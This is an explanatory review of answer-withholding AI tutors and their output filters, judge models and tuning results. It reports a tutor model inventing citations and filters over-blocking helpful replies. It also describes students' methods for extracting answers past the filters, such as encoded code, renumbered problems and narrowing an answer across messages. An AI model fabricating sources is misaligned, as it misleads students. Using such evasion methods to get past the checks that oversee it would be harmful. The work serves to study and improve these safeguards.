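Suppose a student who has done well on loops pastes in the function above and asks why it always returns true. The student's record alone would give a low ceiling, perhaps H2, but the pasted code raises it to H4. Another small model suggests a teaching move, such as asking the student to predict what the program will do, but it can't raise the ceiling. The tutor model then drafts "Your inner loop should start at i + 1," followed by the corrected function.

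The code detector, an ordinary program, checks the draft first. It looks for blocks of C++, using signs such as type names, braces and semicolons, and for C++ in encoded form, an evasion found in real logs. Normally, it lets through short illustrations and templates with blanks. Because the ceiling here is H4, it switches to a strict mode that removes even the opening line of a function. It replaces the corrected function with a sentence in the tutor's voice.

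The detector needs to delay only the code block in a reply. However, it misses solutions written in plain words or in another programming language, and solutions split across several blocks. In this draft, it does not flag "Your inner loop should start at i + 1."

A judge model then checks the draft, because the student is asking about code and the ceiling allows none. The judge also runs during exams and when the first model labels a message as an attempt to get around the rules. It sees the instructions, the draft and any retrieved course material, but not the student's message, so the student can't address it directly. It can allow the draft, send it back for revision or block it, and must give a reason. Here it would send the draft back because it states the fix.

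Hiding the student's message from the judge also has a drawback. A student who asks, "Should j start at i + 1?" has already found the fix and only needs confirmation. The judge would see only that the draft states the fix, and might send it back.

The tutor model is told what is wrong with the draft and gets one chance to rewrite it. It might ask, "What are i and j at the first comparison?" If the rewrite still contains code that the detector rejects, the student gets a fallback reply that points to something useful. Pisan doesn't describe a second check by the judge, so a rewrite that states the fix in different words could still reach the student.

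Pisan prefers rewriting to refusing because students who are refused too often may go back to an unguarded chatbot, and cites the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues as evidence. But the solution button in that experiment was part of the course's own tutor, so students' use of it doesn't show how many would leave a tutor that refused them.

### The tuning runs

To tune the tutor, Pisan wrote scripts for four kinds of student. One was honest but stuck, one kept demanding code, one made false claims to get past the limits, and one tried to override the model's instructions. Each run sent about two dozen messages through the live system and cost less than a dollar.

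The runs produced two main measures. The first is the share of honest turns in which the judge sent the draft back, with a target of at most 5%. The second is the share of replies that stayed within the ceiling and leaked no code, with a target of at least 95%. A stronger model audited the replies afterwards to determine the second measure.

| Run | Honest turns sent back | Replies within the ceiling | Changes since the run above |
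|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% corrected | |
| Second | 43% | 96% | Auditor sees the course sources; strict mode for code; H4 minimum for debugging |
| Third | 0% | 96% | Cite only retrieved sources; H4 minimum for all questions about code |
| Final | 0% | 100% | Don't name the bug or the fix; general facts need no source |

The first run made the tutor look both too strict and too lax, partly because of a measurement error. The auditor had not received the course material the tutor cited, so it treated real citations as unsupported. These rejections made up half of the apparent ceiling violations. Giving the auditor the same sources as the judge raised the score to about 77% without any change to the tutor.

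The remaining violations were mostly partial code. Under pressure, the model wrote the first line of a function or a template with blanks. The detector let these through because they were short or incomplete. Its strict mode fixed this, and compliance rose to 96% in the second run.

In the honest turns, the problem was instead the ceiling, which was so low for students with high mastery estimates that any useful debugging hint exceeded it. The judge was therefore right to send those hints back. Pisan introduced the H4 minimum to allow them, but the share of honest turns sent back stayed at 43%.

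Nobody could tell why, because the system had recorded the judge's verdicts but not its reasons. Once it recorded both, two thirds of the remaining failures turned out to be invented citations. The instructions required the model to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, the model made up a source. The new instructions allowed a citation only if the source was among the material retrieved for that turn. The other third were replies with code above the ceiling. The small model had labeled requests to find a bug as questions instead of attempts, so the H4 minimum had not applied. Extending the minimum to every question about code solved this.

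In the last violations, the model obeyed the ban on code but told the student in words exactly which symbol was wrong. Under the final instructions, the model must point to the area and ask one leading question, without naming the bug or the fix. This seems to remove some of the help the H4 minimum provided. For a bug as small as the one in `isRepeated`, describing the approach in words is almost the same as stating the fix, so a student whose ceiling is H4 may get only an H3 question.

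Pisan's account also mentions more runs than the table shows. After the share of honest turns sent back had reached 0%, the judge in a later run sent one back because it gave no source for a general fact about C++. The citation rule now covers only claims about the course. The later rejection is a reason not to put much weight on a 0% from any one run.

### What two dozen turns can show

With about two dozen turns, the difference between 96% and 100% compliance is one reply. Zero failures in such a small test also leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If each reply has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

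p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24, this gives 11.7%, so a tutor that exceeded its help limit in nearly one reply in eight could still have passed the final run by chance.

The usual formula for error bars would not show this uncertainty, because it multiplies the success rate by the failure rate and so gives error bars of zero width when every reply passes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of these, the Wilson interval, puts the compliance rate for 24 successes out of 24 between 86% and 100%.

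The result for honest turns is weaker still, because they were only part of each run. Pisan doesn't say how many there were, but seven would fit both the 43% figure, which is three out of seven, and the split of the failures into thirds. If there were seven, the true rate of sending back honest turns could be as high as 35% even after a run with no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the 5% target would take 59 honest turns without a failure.

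These calculations assume that the scripted turns are a fair sample of what students will send and that the tutor was not tuned on them. But Pisan found each fault with the same suites that produced the final scores. The fixes might work as well on new messages, but these scores can't show whether they do.

The standard remedy is to set some test cases aside and never use them for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI agents automatically, used 81 cases for tuning and set aside 19. After one round of tuning, the score rose by 11.1 percentage points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the others, which suggests that the improvement was real. With only four to eight cases set aside, a single case changes the score by 12 to 25 points, so the comparison reveals little except gross failure. Pisan would therefore need many more scripted turns before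 setting any aside. A run costs less than a dollar, so cost isn't much of an obstacle.

Both scripted students had accounts with every skill already mastered, because otherwise the tutor might have started an exam instead of giving help. The runs therefore tested the low ceilings for strong students but not the higher ones for students still learning the material. Those students are the most likely to need help, and a judge that checks the tutor's replies to them has to decide whether a longer explanation is still within the limit.

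Even an accurate 0% for honest turns would be weak evidence that the tutor is helpful. A tutor that replied to every question with "Good effort, keep looking" would stay within its ceiling and give the judge few grounds for rejecting its drafts. The measure is meant to detect over-blocking, but many of the rejected drafts had real faults, such as invented citations. The rate fell partly because the drafts improved and partly because Pisan relaxed the judge's rules.

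No students took part in these tests. Pisan doesn't claim that the tutor improves learning, and plans a controlled study in which students take a test without the tutor two weeks after a unit.

### Other designs that separate the decision from the wording

*Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance* (Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues, 2026) describes MALA, a system that leaves the decision to a language model. The model reads the student's message and sends it to one of four modules, for hints, explanations, feedback on the student's work, or anything else. Requests for a solution go to the hint module, which first works out in hidden text how small a hint would be enough. Because each module has its own prompt, mistakes are easier to trace than with one long prompt, and a teacher can make hints less revealing without affecting the feedback. But a student's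 wording can influence the choice of module, and no filter checks the reply. Gabelmann and colleagues expect some students to disguise an exercise as a request for an explanation.

Students used MALA during the last three weeks of a university statistics course, starting 128 conversations under 62 usernames. GPT-5 classified 95 of the 97 conversations with more than one turn as genuine attempts to learn. The study didn't measure how often the tutor leaked solutions. It shows one test in which a researcher asked for a solution repeatedly and with growing urgency, and the tutor kept refusing.

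Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, keeps the decision in ordinary code, as Pisan does. The system's specialists are mostly sets of rules, although Kadir calls the design an ensemble of specialized language models. One tracks mastery, others propose hints or encouragement, and another can veto a hint if the student hasn't tried the problem yet. The code resolves conflicts between them by a fixed order of priority. Then a single call to GPT-4o-mini puts the decision into words.

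In 2,400 simulated conversations, the ensemble always followed the rule that a student must try before getting a hint, while the same model with one general prompt followed it 62.4% of the time. Full compliance is to be expected when code enforces the rule. It doesn't show that the wording never leaks the answer, because Kadir describes no check on the finished reply.

The simulated students' mastery estimates rose by 0.70 with the general prompt and by 0.40 with the ensemble. The general-prompt tutor gave 6.8 hints per conversation, about 15 times the ensemble's 0.44. Kadir argues that the extra help inflated the students' performance without improving their knowledge. This is plausible, but the simulation didn't test the students later without the tutor, which would show such a difference. Six human experts compared 24 pairs of conversations and preferred the ensemble in 132 of their 144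 judgments. In a few cases they preferred the general prompt, for example when the ensemble gave unnecessary guidance on sums as easy as 1 + 1.

None of these tests shows how people respond when a tutor holds them to a limit. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a tutor called CoMeT, though its limit works differently. CoMeT divides a programming task into decisions, such as whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount. For each decision, it asks a question, then adds a specific hint, then works through a similar but smaller problem. If the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind. If all three attempts fail, it gives its own answer to that decision and moves on.

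In the experiment, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor was CoMeT, one only asked questions, and one gave answers on request. Learners found CoMeT less frustrating than the tutor that only asked questions. Both had a safety rule that released help when a learner was giving up or had been stuck for many rounds. Hou and colleagues count this as giving the full answer. It happened in one session in sixteen with CoMeT and one in six with the question-only tutor.

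That count doesn't include the individual decisions that CoMeT revealed after three failed attempts. CoMeT also put its own plans or code into the learner's workspace twice as often as the tutor that answered on request, so it did much of the work even though it rarely gave a full answer. The study didn't measure what people learned.

Still, under Pisan's design, a student stuck on the same loop might keep getting leading questions until the stored mastery estimate changes. CoMeT gives more help within the same conversation, but a learner who ignores three rounds of hints gets the answer to that decision without having to work it out.

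## Measuring each part of an output filter: what stops leaks and what it costs

Pisan's test runs covered about two dozen messages each and didn't show how much the code detector, the judge model and the fallback reply each contributed. Kadir's release-control study, published in August 2026, measures these contributions on a larger scale by running the same drafts through several versions of a filter, counting the remaining leaks and measuring the loss of helpfulness. It also tests prepared replies that need no language model.

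### Five levels of disclosure

Before the tutor model writes, the software sets one of five disclosure levels for the reply. A0 allows the least, A1 allows a scaffold, and A4 releases the answer. For the coat problem, an A0 reply might ask what the student has tried, an A1 reply might ask how much Mikhael spent altogether, and an A4 reply would say that he made $90.

The more generous levels require permission from the platform for the specific problem. Kadir tested this permission check with 100 requests. The software accepted all 60 with valid permission, which covered the answer, an example with the same structure, or an accommodation for notation. It rejected the 20 requests in which students only claimed to have permission and the 20 whose permission didn't match the request. The permission is a stored record, so students can't change it by arguing, and the same is true of Pisan's help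 limit.

A filter can also correct a tutor that withholds too much. Of 20 cases where A4 applied, the model gave the answer directly in only 14. The filter replaced the other six replies with a prepared one, and all 20 final replies contained the answer.

### The release rule

The draft then goes through one or two checks. First, a checker written in ordinary code applies fixed rules to the wording. Then an optional judge model reads the draft along with the whole conversation, because several replies that are harmless on their own can add up to an answer. If the draft fails either check, the student gets a fallback reply prepared for that disclosure level, whereas Pisan's tutor gives the model a second attempt.

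With y for the draft, h for the conversation so far and a for the disclosure level, the rule is

release(y) = y if C(y, a) = 1 and V(h, y, a) = 1, and F(a) otherwise.

C is 1 if the checker passes the draft, V is 1 if the judge model passes it, and F(a) is the fallback for that level. Suppose a student at A1 has found the 450 and asks what to do next. A checker that looks for the final answer will stop the draft "Take 20% of 450, which is 90." The draft "Now take a fifth of that" contains no number from the solution, so only the judge model is likely to reject it.

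Security engineers call this arrangement complete mediation, meaning that nothing gets out without going through the check. Kadir can guarantee this by design, as long as nobody tampers with the platform's code and the tutor has no other way to send text. But this doesn't guarantee that C and V will detect every leak. If the reference solution is wrong, for example, the gate can work as designed and still let through a reply that gives the answer away.

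Amer and colleagues show that when no algorithm can decide whether a text violates a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. Kadir's main test helps estimate how much useful help a student would lose in practice.

### The same 599 drafts

Gemini 3.5 wrote a reply to each of 599 prompts, and Kadir applied different filters to the same replies. Three judge models, all versions of Gemini, then checked the results for leaks, with no label showing which filter had produced each reply. They also scored helpfulness from 1 to 2. The table includes three tutors without a filter for comparison, two of which produce replies from templates by fixed rules instead of with a language model.

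| Tutor | Drafts replaced | Flagged by at least two judges | Flagged by at least one judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no filter | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.918 |
| Gemini 3.5, hybrid filter | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.383 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict filter | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.298 |
| Gemini 2.5, no filter | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.897 |
| Template, always A0 | 0 | 0 | 252 | 1.248 |
| Template, always A1 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 1.370 |

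By the majority count, the strict filter reduced the leak rate from 30% of replies to zero, but it did so by replacing 97% of the drafts. These must have included nearly all of the 181 flagged drafts, so the other 400 or so were drafts that the panel had considered acceptable. That is roughly 96% of the 418 drafts the panel accepted. Some of those 400 were probably leaks that the panel missed, but the filter still blocked far too many acceptable drafts.

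The helpfulness scores also allow a rough estimate of how good the fallbacks were. If the drafts that passed were as helpful as the average draft, the fallbacks averaged about 1.28 under both the strict filter and the hybrid filter, which replaced fewer drafts. Each replacement therefore lowered a reply's helpfulness by about 0.64 points on a scale that spans only one point, and the total loss depended mainly on how many drafts the filter replaced.

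Kadir also tested the parts of the filter separately. The checker with its fallback left 11 majority flags, and adding the judge model left 14. A second check should only replace more drafts, so the three extra flags probably came from fallback replies or from inconsistent judging. The judge model brought no reliable improvement in this test. Kadir attributes the large drop in leaks to the fallback, which contains so little about the problem that it is safe but doesn't help the student much.

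The scores may exaggerate this drawback, because automatic grading tends to give full replies higher scores. Kadir's test situations come from TutorBench, a collection of 1,490 tutoring tasks in science, math and computing. In *TUTORBENCH*, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues also used the tasks to grade ChatGPT's study mode, which scored 47%, compared with 55% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode scored lower partly because it often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question, so its replies met fewer of the grading criteria.

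TutorBench is also only partly suited to testing withholding. In one of its three task types, the student has already seen an explanation of the answer and asks about a detail. In another, the tutor has to correct the student's finished solution. A full reply is appropriate in both, but Kadir's test allowed only A0 or A1. If the 599 prompts included many such tasks, some of the 181 flagged replies were what a good tutor would have written.

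### Leaving the language model out

Under the strict filter, only 18 of the 599 replies were the language model's own. The A1 template, which doesn't use the model, scored higher than the strict filter on both helpfulness (1.370 against 1.298) and math quality (1.769 against 1.624). Neither system had any majority flags. For a designer who wants this level of caution, the template is the better choice on these measures, and it avoids generating drafts that the filter will discard.

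The test probably overstates how useful the template is, though, because it scored single replies. A prepared scaffold may be fine the first time, but a student who got the same kind five times in a row would probably find the fifth less useful. The template had no failures on the 599 prompts, but these cover only 394 different problems, and the formula from Carter and Woolson puts the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in 394 at 0.76%.

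Kadir hoped a program could learn when to use each level from records of ASSISTments, an online system for practising and testing math, but always choosing A1 worked better. The trained program scored 1.265 on helpfulness, and at least one judge flagged 232 of its replies, compared with 54 for A1. The records were poor training data because nobody had assigned the different kinds of help at random, and the reward depended partly on whether a type of event recorded a correct answer.

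Gemini 2.5, an older model, had 19 majority flags without any filter and scored 1.897 on helpfulness. Switching to it therefore removed about 90% of the flags and lowered helpfulness by 0.02 points, while the hybrid filter removed 92% and lowered helpfulness by 0.54. Kadir leaves Gemini 2.5 out of the matched comparison because its drafts were different, so other differences in the setup could explain part of the result. Still, trying another tutor model is an easy first step, and any filter added afterwards would have fewer leaks to catch.

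### Tests on new material

Kadir adjusted the checker's rules on a set of difficult replies until it classified all of them correctly, but on a new set it caught none of the leaks. Rules about wording catch the kinds of disguised leaks that their author has already seen. The text patterns in Maiorano's test had a similar limitation and failed on Portuguese requests.

The judge model did better on new material. Each set contained 100 leaks and 100 acceptable replies.

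| Judge model | Leaks caught | Acceptable replies wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Fresh set, with answers in encoded form | 83 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

In a class where 30 of 1,000 drafts leak, the judge would stop about 25 leaks and 39 good replies at the rates measured on the fresh set. At the first set's false-alarm rate, it would stop 165 good replies. Kadir wrote and labeled both sets, so results on real drafts could differ again.

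A larger test used 40 new problems and 12 ways of trying to extract the answer from the tutor, for 480 conversations in total. Before the model wrote any replies, Kadir registered a digital fingerprint of the plan with a timestamping service, which makes it hard to change the analysis afterwards to suit the results. The first run failed because all 38 calls to the judge model returned an error, so Kadir started again with new problems and a working judge.

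| Kind of attempt | Conversations | Majority flags without the filter | Majority flags with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 320 | 22 | 2 |
| Several messages | 160 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 480 | 42 | 8 |

The share of conversations with a leak fell from 8.8% to 1.7%, a drop of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 13.1). Of the 42 conversations that had leaked, 35 became safe. One previously safe conversation leaked after a fallback reply, so even prepared text can reveal something in the wrong context.

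The filter replaced 336 of 800 replies, or 42%, and helpfulness fell by 0.19, a smaller drop than in the first test. The judge model made a larger share of the rejections this time, rejecting 219 of the 683 drafts that passed the checker. Kadir didn't repeat this test without the judge model, so it is unclear how many of those rejections prevented a leak.

The most persistent leaks came from students who narrowed down a numerical answer by asking, over several messages, what range it fell in. This worked in 7 of 40 conversations without the filter and 4 with it, even though the judge model could read the whole conversation. Each reply reveals very little, so it is hard to say which one the filter should have stopped. Spreading the questions over several sessions would make the pattern even harder to detect.

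All eight remaining leaks occurred at A0, and six involved the same one of the 40 problems. Fixing whatever went wrong with that problem might remove most of the leaks. But a different set of 40 could have included several problems like it, or none.

### What the automatic judges missed

These counts depend on the three judge models, which disagreed widely. The oldest judge flagged more than half of the unfiltered conversations among the 480, and the newest flagged 3%.

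| Judge model | Flags without the filter | Flags with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 275 | 219 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 0 |

All three judge models found fewer leaks with the filter, but the size of the reduction depended on the judge. One of these models was also the judge inside the filter, so it had already approved many of the replies it later graded and would tend to overlook the same leaks again.

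The disagreement also helps explain an odd result in the test with 599 drafts. At least one judge flagged 252 replies from the A0 template and only 54 from the A1 template, although A0 is supposed to reveal less. Either the judges applied a much stricter standard at A0, or many of the A0 flags were false alarms. Counting every reply that at least one judge flagged is therefore a poor way to measure leaks.

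Kadir then had three people rate 120 of the conversations, each with and without the filter. The raters didn't know which version they were reading. Among versions with a usable verdict, a majority of raters found leaks in 32 of 117 unfiltered ones (27%) and 16 of 119 filtered ones (13%). By this measure the filter removed about half of the leaks, compared with four fifths by the automatic panel's figures.

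The raters also found the filtered replies less helpful, by 0.54, 0.53 and 0.75 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the drop in helpfulness isn't just a quirk of automatic grading. For 38 of the 120 filtered versions, each rater marked correctness as not applicable, presumably because the fallback contained no math to check.

The panel caught only 5 of the 48 leaks (10.4%) identified by the human majority, and it raised about 2 false alarms in the other 188 cases. If it was equally insensitive in the test with 599 drafts, zero flags would be compatible with as many as 27 leaks, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The true number was probably lower for the strict filter, since nearly all of its replies were prepared text.

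It is sometimes possible to correct for a judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening. If p is the share of replies that the judge flags, q₁ the share of real leaks it catches, and q₀ the share of other replies it correctly passes, then

true leak rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed leaks. With Kadir's figures, the panel misses nine leaks in ten, so the denominator is only about 0.09, and each additional percentage point of flags adds nearly 11 points to the estimated leak rate. The formula turns the panel's 8.8% into 82% and its 1.7% into 6%. Neither is close to the human figures of 27% and 13%, and the 95% interval around the 82% runs from about 6% to 100%, so the correction isn't useful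 for this panel.

The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Agreement between pairs of Kadir's raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Kadir added the human ratings after the main analysis, treats them as exploratory, and doesn't use them to adjust the panel's results.

### When judges and people agree

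Other studies report much better agreement about leaks. Kopytskyi and colleagues had a computer science student rate 40 replies from the SocraticRepair comparison, and found a kappa of 0.83 between the student and the judge model. But at the leak rates the judge reported, 40 random replies would contain only one or two leaks, so a single different verdict could have changed the kappa substantially.

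*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Three researchers in educational AI held four workshops to agree on what counts as a leak, then independently rated 180 replies from tutors in math, physics and chemistry. Their agreement was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. Agreement among Kadir's raters was 0.43. The judge model's agreement with the three researchers was 0.87.

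Their rules are quite specific. A reply leaks if it states a result, concept or link in the reasoning that the student was expected to find, even in an equivalent form such as "20 + 4" for 24. Repeating something the student has already said never counts as a leak, and neither does asking a question or narrowing the scope without giving content. Kadir's definition is harder to apply because it also covers replies that narrow the search too far, and people can reasonably disagree about how far that is. The judge in *EduFair-Bench* was also told to flag a reply when in doubt, which should reduce missed leaks but increase false alarms. The 0.87 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have refined their rules on the same conversations.

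Grading criteria written for each problem can help too. In one TutorBench task, a reply loses points if it reveals the final answer, 2.74. That is much easier to judge than whether a reply says too much. Across all kinds of criteria, the judge model agreed with human experts 78% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (75%).

However, an automatic classifier can be inaccurate even when human raters agree. In the study by Lee, Park and colleagues, two researchers rated 300 replies by hand and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Of the 175 replies they labeled as complete solutions, the study's automatic classifier labeled only 116 correctly and rated 57 as explanations, one level lower. It rated only nine explanations as solutions. These errors hardly affect the study's main finding, since both labels count as high levels of help. But a filter that used this classifier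 to block solutions and allow explanations would let about a third of the solutions through.

Using several judges and following the majority doesn't fully solve the problem. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), three models from different companies checked AI-written math problems for faults. People reviewed the 1,616 cases where the models disagreed and sided with the outvoted model in 26% of them. This suggests that a flag from only one judge often deserves review, although the task wasn't leak detection. Kadir's three judges all came from one company, which makes them more likely to share the same errors.

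Measuring how many leaks the judges miss still requires human labels, but the number can be manageable. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge catches 90% of what it should and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, and about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the corrected rate to a range of 10 percentage points. Kadir's 236 usable verdicts would have been enough for a judge like that.

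## Keeping a record of what each student has been told

Kadir's judge model reads the whole conversation before approving a reply, but it retains nothing when the student opens a new chat. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) describes an output filter that keeps a ledger for each student across chats. The ledger records the steps and methods the tutor has revealed for each problem, and the filter checks every new reply against it.

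A filter that judges one conversation at a time can miss several workarounds. A student can ask for one intermediate step per conversation, so that no single conversation reveals much, or start a new conversation after a refusal. A student can also change the numbers in the problem, ask for a full worked solution as practice, and apply the method to the real problem. This renumbered variant can work even within one conversation, because the worked solution need not contain any result from the assigned problem.

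Older tutoring programs could easily recognize a repeated problem because every exercise came from their own collection. A language-model tutor accepts whatever the student types, so the software has to work out whether two problems are the same.

### The graph and the ledger

Muttineni and colleagues give the example of a bus that travels for 3 hours at 54 km per hour, then for 2 hours at 41 km per hour. The fare is 7 cents per km, and the student has to find the total fare.

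When a student first brings a problem, a solver (a language model or ordinary math software) produces a reference solution. The filter turns this into a typed solution graph, which labels each step with its result and the kind of skill it uses.

| Step | Result | Type | Steps it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distance | 54 × 3 = 162 | Multiplication | None |
| Second distance | 41 × 2 = 82 | Multiplication | None |
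| Total distance | 162 + 82 = 244 | Addition | Both distances |
| Fare in cents | 244 × 7 = 1,708 | Multiplication | Total distance |

The ledger stores this graph, a count of refusals, and three sets. D contains the results the tutor has disclosed, M contains the types of step it has shown in worked solutions, and S contains the steps for which the student has submitted a correct result.

The filter uses the tutor's draft to find the right entry in the ledger, rather than the student's request, so rewording the request makes no difference. It links a draft to a problem if the draft states one of the results in the problem's graph or contains a worked solution with the same pattern of step types as the graph. In a renumbered variant, the bus might travel for 2 hours at 72 km per hour and 4 hours at 35, with a fare of 5 cents per km. The results are then 144, 140, 284 and 1,420, but the pattern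 is still two multiplications, an addition and a multiplication.

### What the student could now work out

The filter next calculates which steps the student could derive from everything the tutor has revealed. This set is called the closure, C:

C = D ∪ {v ∈ V : t(v) ∈ M and parents(v) ⊆ C}

V is the set of all steps, t(v) is the type of step v, and parents(v) are the steps that v depends on. The calculation starts with the disclosed results in C, then repeatedly adds any step whose type the tutor has shown and whose parents are already in C, until no such steps remain to be added.

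Let C′ be the closure if the draft went out. The filter releases the draft only if

final answer ∉ C′ and |C′ \ S| / |V \ S| ≤ τ.

The fraction is the share of steps the student could now derive, excluding those already done. The budget τ is the largest share allowed. If the draft fails, the student gets a guiding question about the earliest blocked step.

Suppose the student has worked out the 162 and τ is 0.5. Three steps remain.

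| Draft | Remaining steps the student could derive | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 82 | 82 | 1/3 | Release |
| Then states 244 | 82 and 244 | 2/3 | Withhold |
| Full worked variant instead | 82, 244 and 1,708 | 3/3 | Withhold |

The worked variant doesn't disclose any of these numbers, but it shows multiplication and addition, so the student could work out the two distances, add them and find the fare. The filter would withhold this draft at any budget because the final answer is in the closure.

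The rule can disclose too much when students ask for steps in a different order. A student who asked for the total distance first would get 244, because that counts as only one of the three remaining steps. The closure works forwards, so it doesn't include 82, which the student no longer needs to find. Even at τ = 0.25, a student who had done nothing could get 244, one step out of four, and would only have to multiply it by 7. Counting every step that a disclosed result makes unnecessary would fix this.

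Copied answers could make the ledger inaccurate, just as they can distort a mastery estimate. If the tutor discloses 82 and the student types it back, the ledger might count that step as the student's own work. Only two steps would then remain, and the budget would allow the tutor to disclose 244.

The graph also covers only one way to solve the problem. A student could instead find the fare for each part of the trip, 1,134 and 574 cents, and add them. A worked variant that used this method would have a different pattern, so the filter would probably not link it to the assigned problem.

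### Three thousand simulated problems

Muttineni and colleagues first tested the ledger in a simulation with 3,000 problems of four to eight steps. Simulated students who wanted the answer had twelve sessions, already knew about a third of the skill types, and remembered everything the tutor revealed. The leak rate is the share of attempts after which the student had the final answer.

At τ = 0.5, the ledger reduced leaks through renumbered variants from 100% to 10.6%. For students who asked for one step per session, the leak rate was 24.6% with the ledger and 33.8% with a filter that applied the same rule but kept no record between sessions. Muttineni and colleagues attribute the remaining step-by-step leaks to students who could already do some of the steps, which no filter can prevent.

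They also measured how much each way of recognizing a problem contributed.

| What the filter compared | Leaks, one step per session | Leaks, renumbered variants |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | 30.6% | 94.1% |
| Also results in the reply | 26.3% | 94.1% |
| Also pattern of steps, with stricter matching after refusals | 24.6% | 10.6% |

Loosening the filter's criteria for a match after each refusal roughly halves its chance of missing the next variant. Without this change, 27.1% of attempts with variants succeeded. The simulated filter missed 2% of variants, so a student with twelve attempts had about a 22% chance of getting at least one through. Halving the miss rate after each refusal reduces that chance to about 4%. The leak rates with and without the change both fit these figures if about another 7% of students could finish without a miss, presumably because they already knew enough.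 However, looser criteria could also make the filter confuse different problems, so a student who has had one refusal may get others by mistake.

### The price of a strict budget

The simulation also included honest students, who asked for hints when they were stuck and requested a result only after two hints had failed. With τ at 0.5, strong students finished 99.5% of problems and weak students 94.0%. The table shows how the weak students did at other budgets.

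| Budget τ | Leaks, one step per session | Problems weak honest students finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 85.9% |
| 0.40 | 19.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 24.6% | 94.0% |
| 0.60 | 27.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 33.0% | 95.2% |

Lowering τ from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces leaks by 8.4 percentage points and completion by 1.2 points, which looks like a good trade. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces leaks by another 11 points but completion by 8.1 points. If weak honest students bring 1,000 problems to the tutor, they finish 81 fewer. For someone who considers an unfinished problem as bad as a leak, lowering τ to 0.25 is worthwhile only if attempts to extract answers make up more than about 42% of the combined total of those attempts and weak honest students' problems.

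### Two small tutors

The second test used replies from two real tutor models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, to 60 four-step word problems. Scripts again simulated the students. Muttineni and colleagues passed the same replies through a filter that checked each reply for the final answer, a filter that applied the release rule within one session, and the full ledger.

| Measure and tutor model | No filter | Each reply | Each session | Ledger |
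|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, renumbered variants, Qwen | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Leaks, renumbered variants, Phi | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Leaks, one step per session, Qwen | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Leaks, one step per session, Phi | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Honest students finished, Qwen | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Honest students finished, Phi | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

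The ledger was the only filter that stopped renumbered variants, but it did no better than the session filter when students asked for one step at a time. Muttineni and colleagues suggest that problems with only four steps are too short for the ledger to help much. The modest gain in the simulation came from longer problems and twelve sessions.

Most of the remaining leaks came from the parser, a language model that lists the operations in each problem. The parser recognized 82% of the variants, and Phi's leak rate of 0.18 equals the share the parser missed. In an earlier run, the two tutor models did their own parsing and recognized only 72% and 57% of variants, with leak rates of 0.20 and 0.43. A late-2026 model would probably parse such simple problems much better.

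The parser never matched two different problems, but all 60 problems came from six templates, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Five operations give 625 possible four-step patterns, and school exercises probably use a few of them very often. For example, a problem about a stall's weekly takings from adult and child tickets can have the same pattern as the bus fare problem. The filter might then refuse to show a worked solution to the ticket problem to a student whose homework is about buses.

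### Is a worked example a leak?

The ledger is best at blocking worked solutions to similar problems, which are also a well-supported way to teach. *Organizing Instruction and Study to Improve Student Learning* (2007), a guide from the US Institute of Education Sciences, recommends alternating worked solutions with similar problems for students to solve. In its example, a student studies the solution to 12 + 2x = 15 and then solves 5 + 3x = 20. Both take a subtraction and a division, so if the second equation were in the ledger, the filter would withhold the solution to the first.

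IES rates the evidence for this recommendation as moderate because most of it comes from laboratories. In one set of experiments, some eighth- and ninth-graders solved eight algebra problems, while others studied four worked solutions and solved four problems. Those who studied the solutions took less time and did better on a later test. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples raised results by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. The effect was smaller when students also had to explain the examples to themselves.

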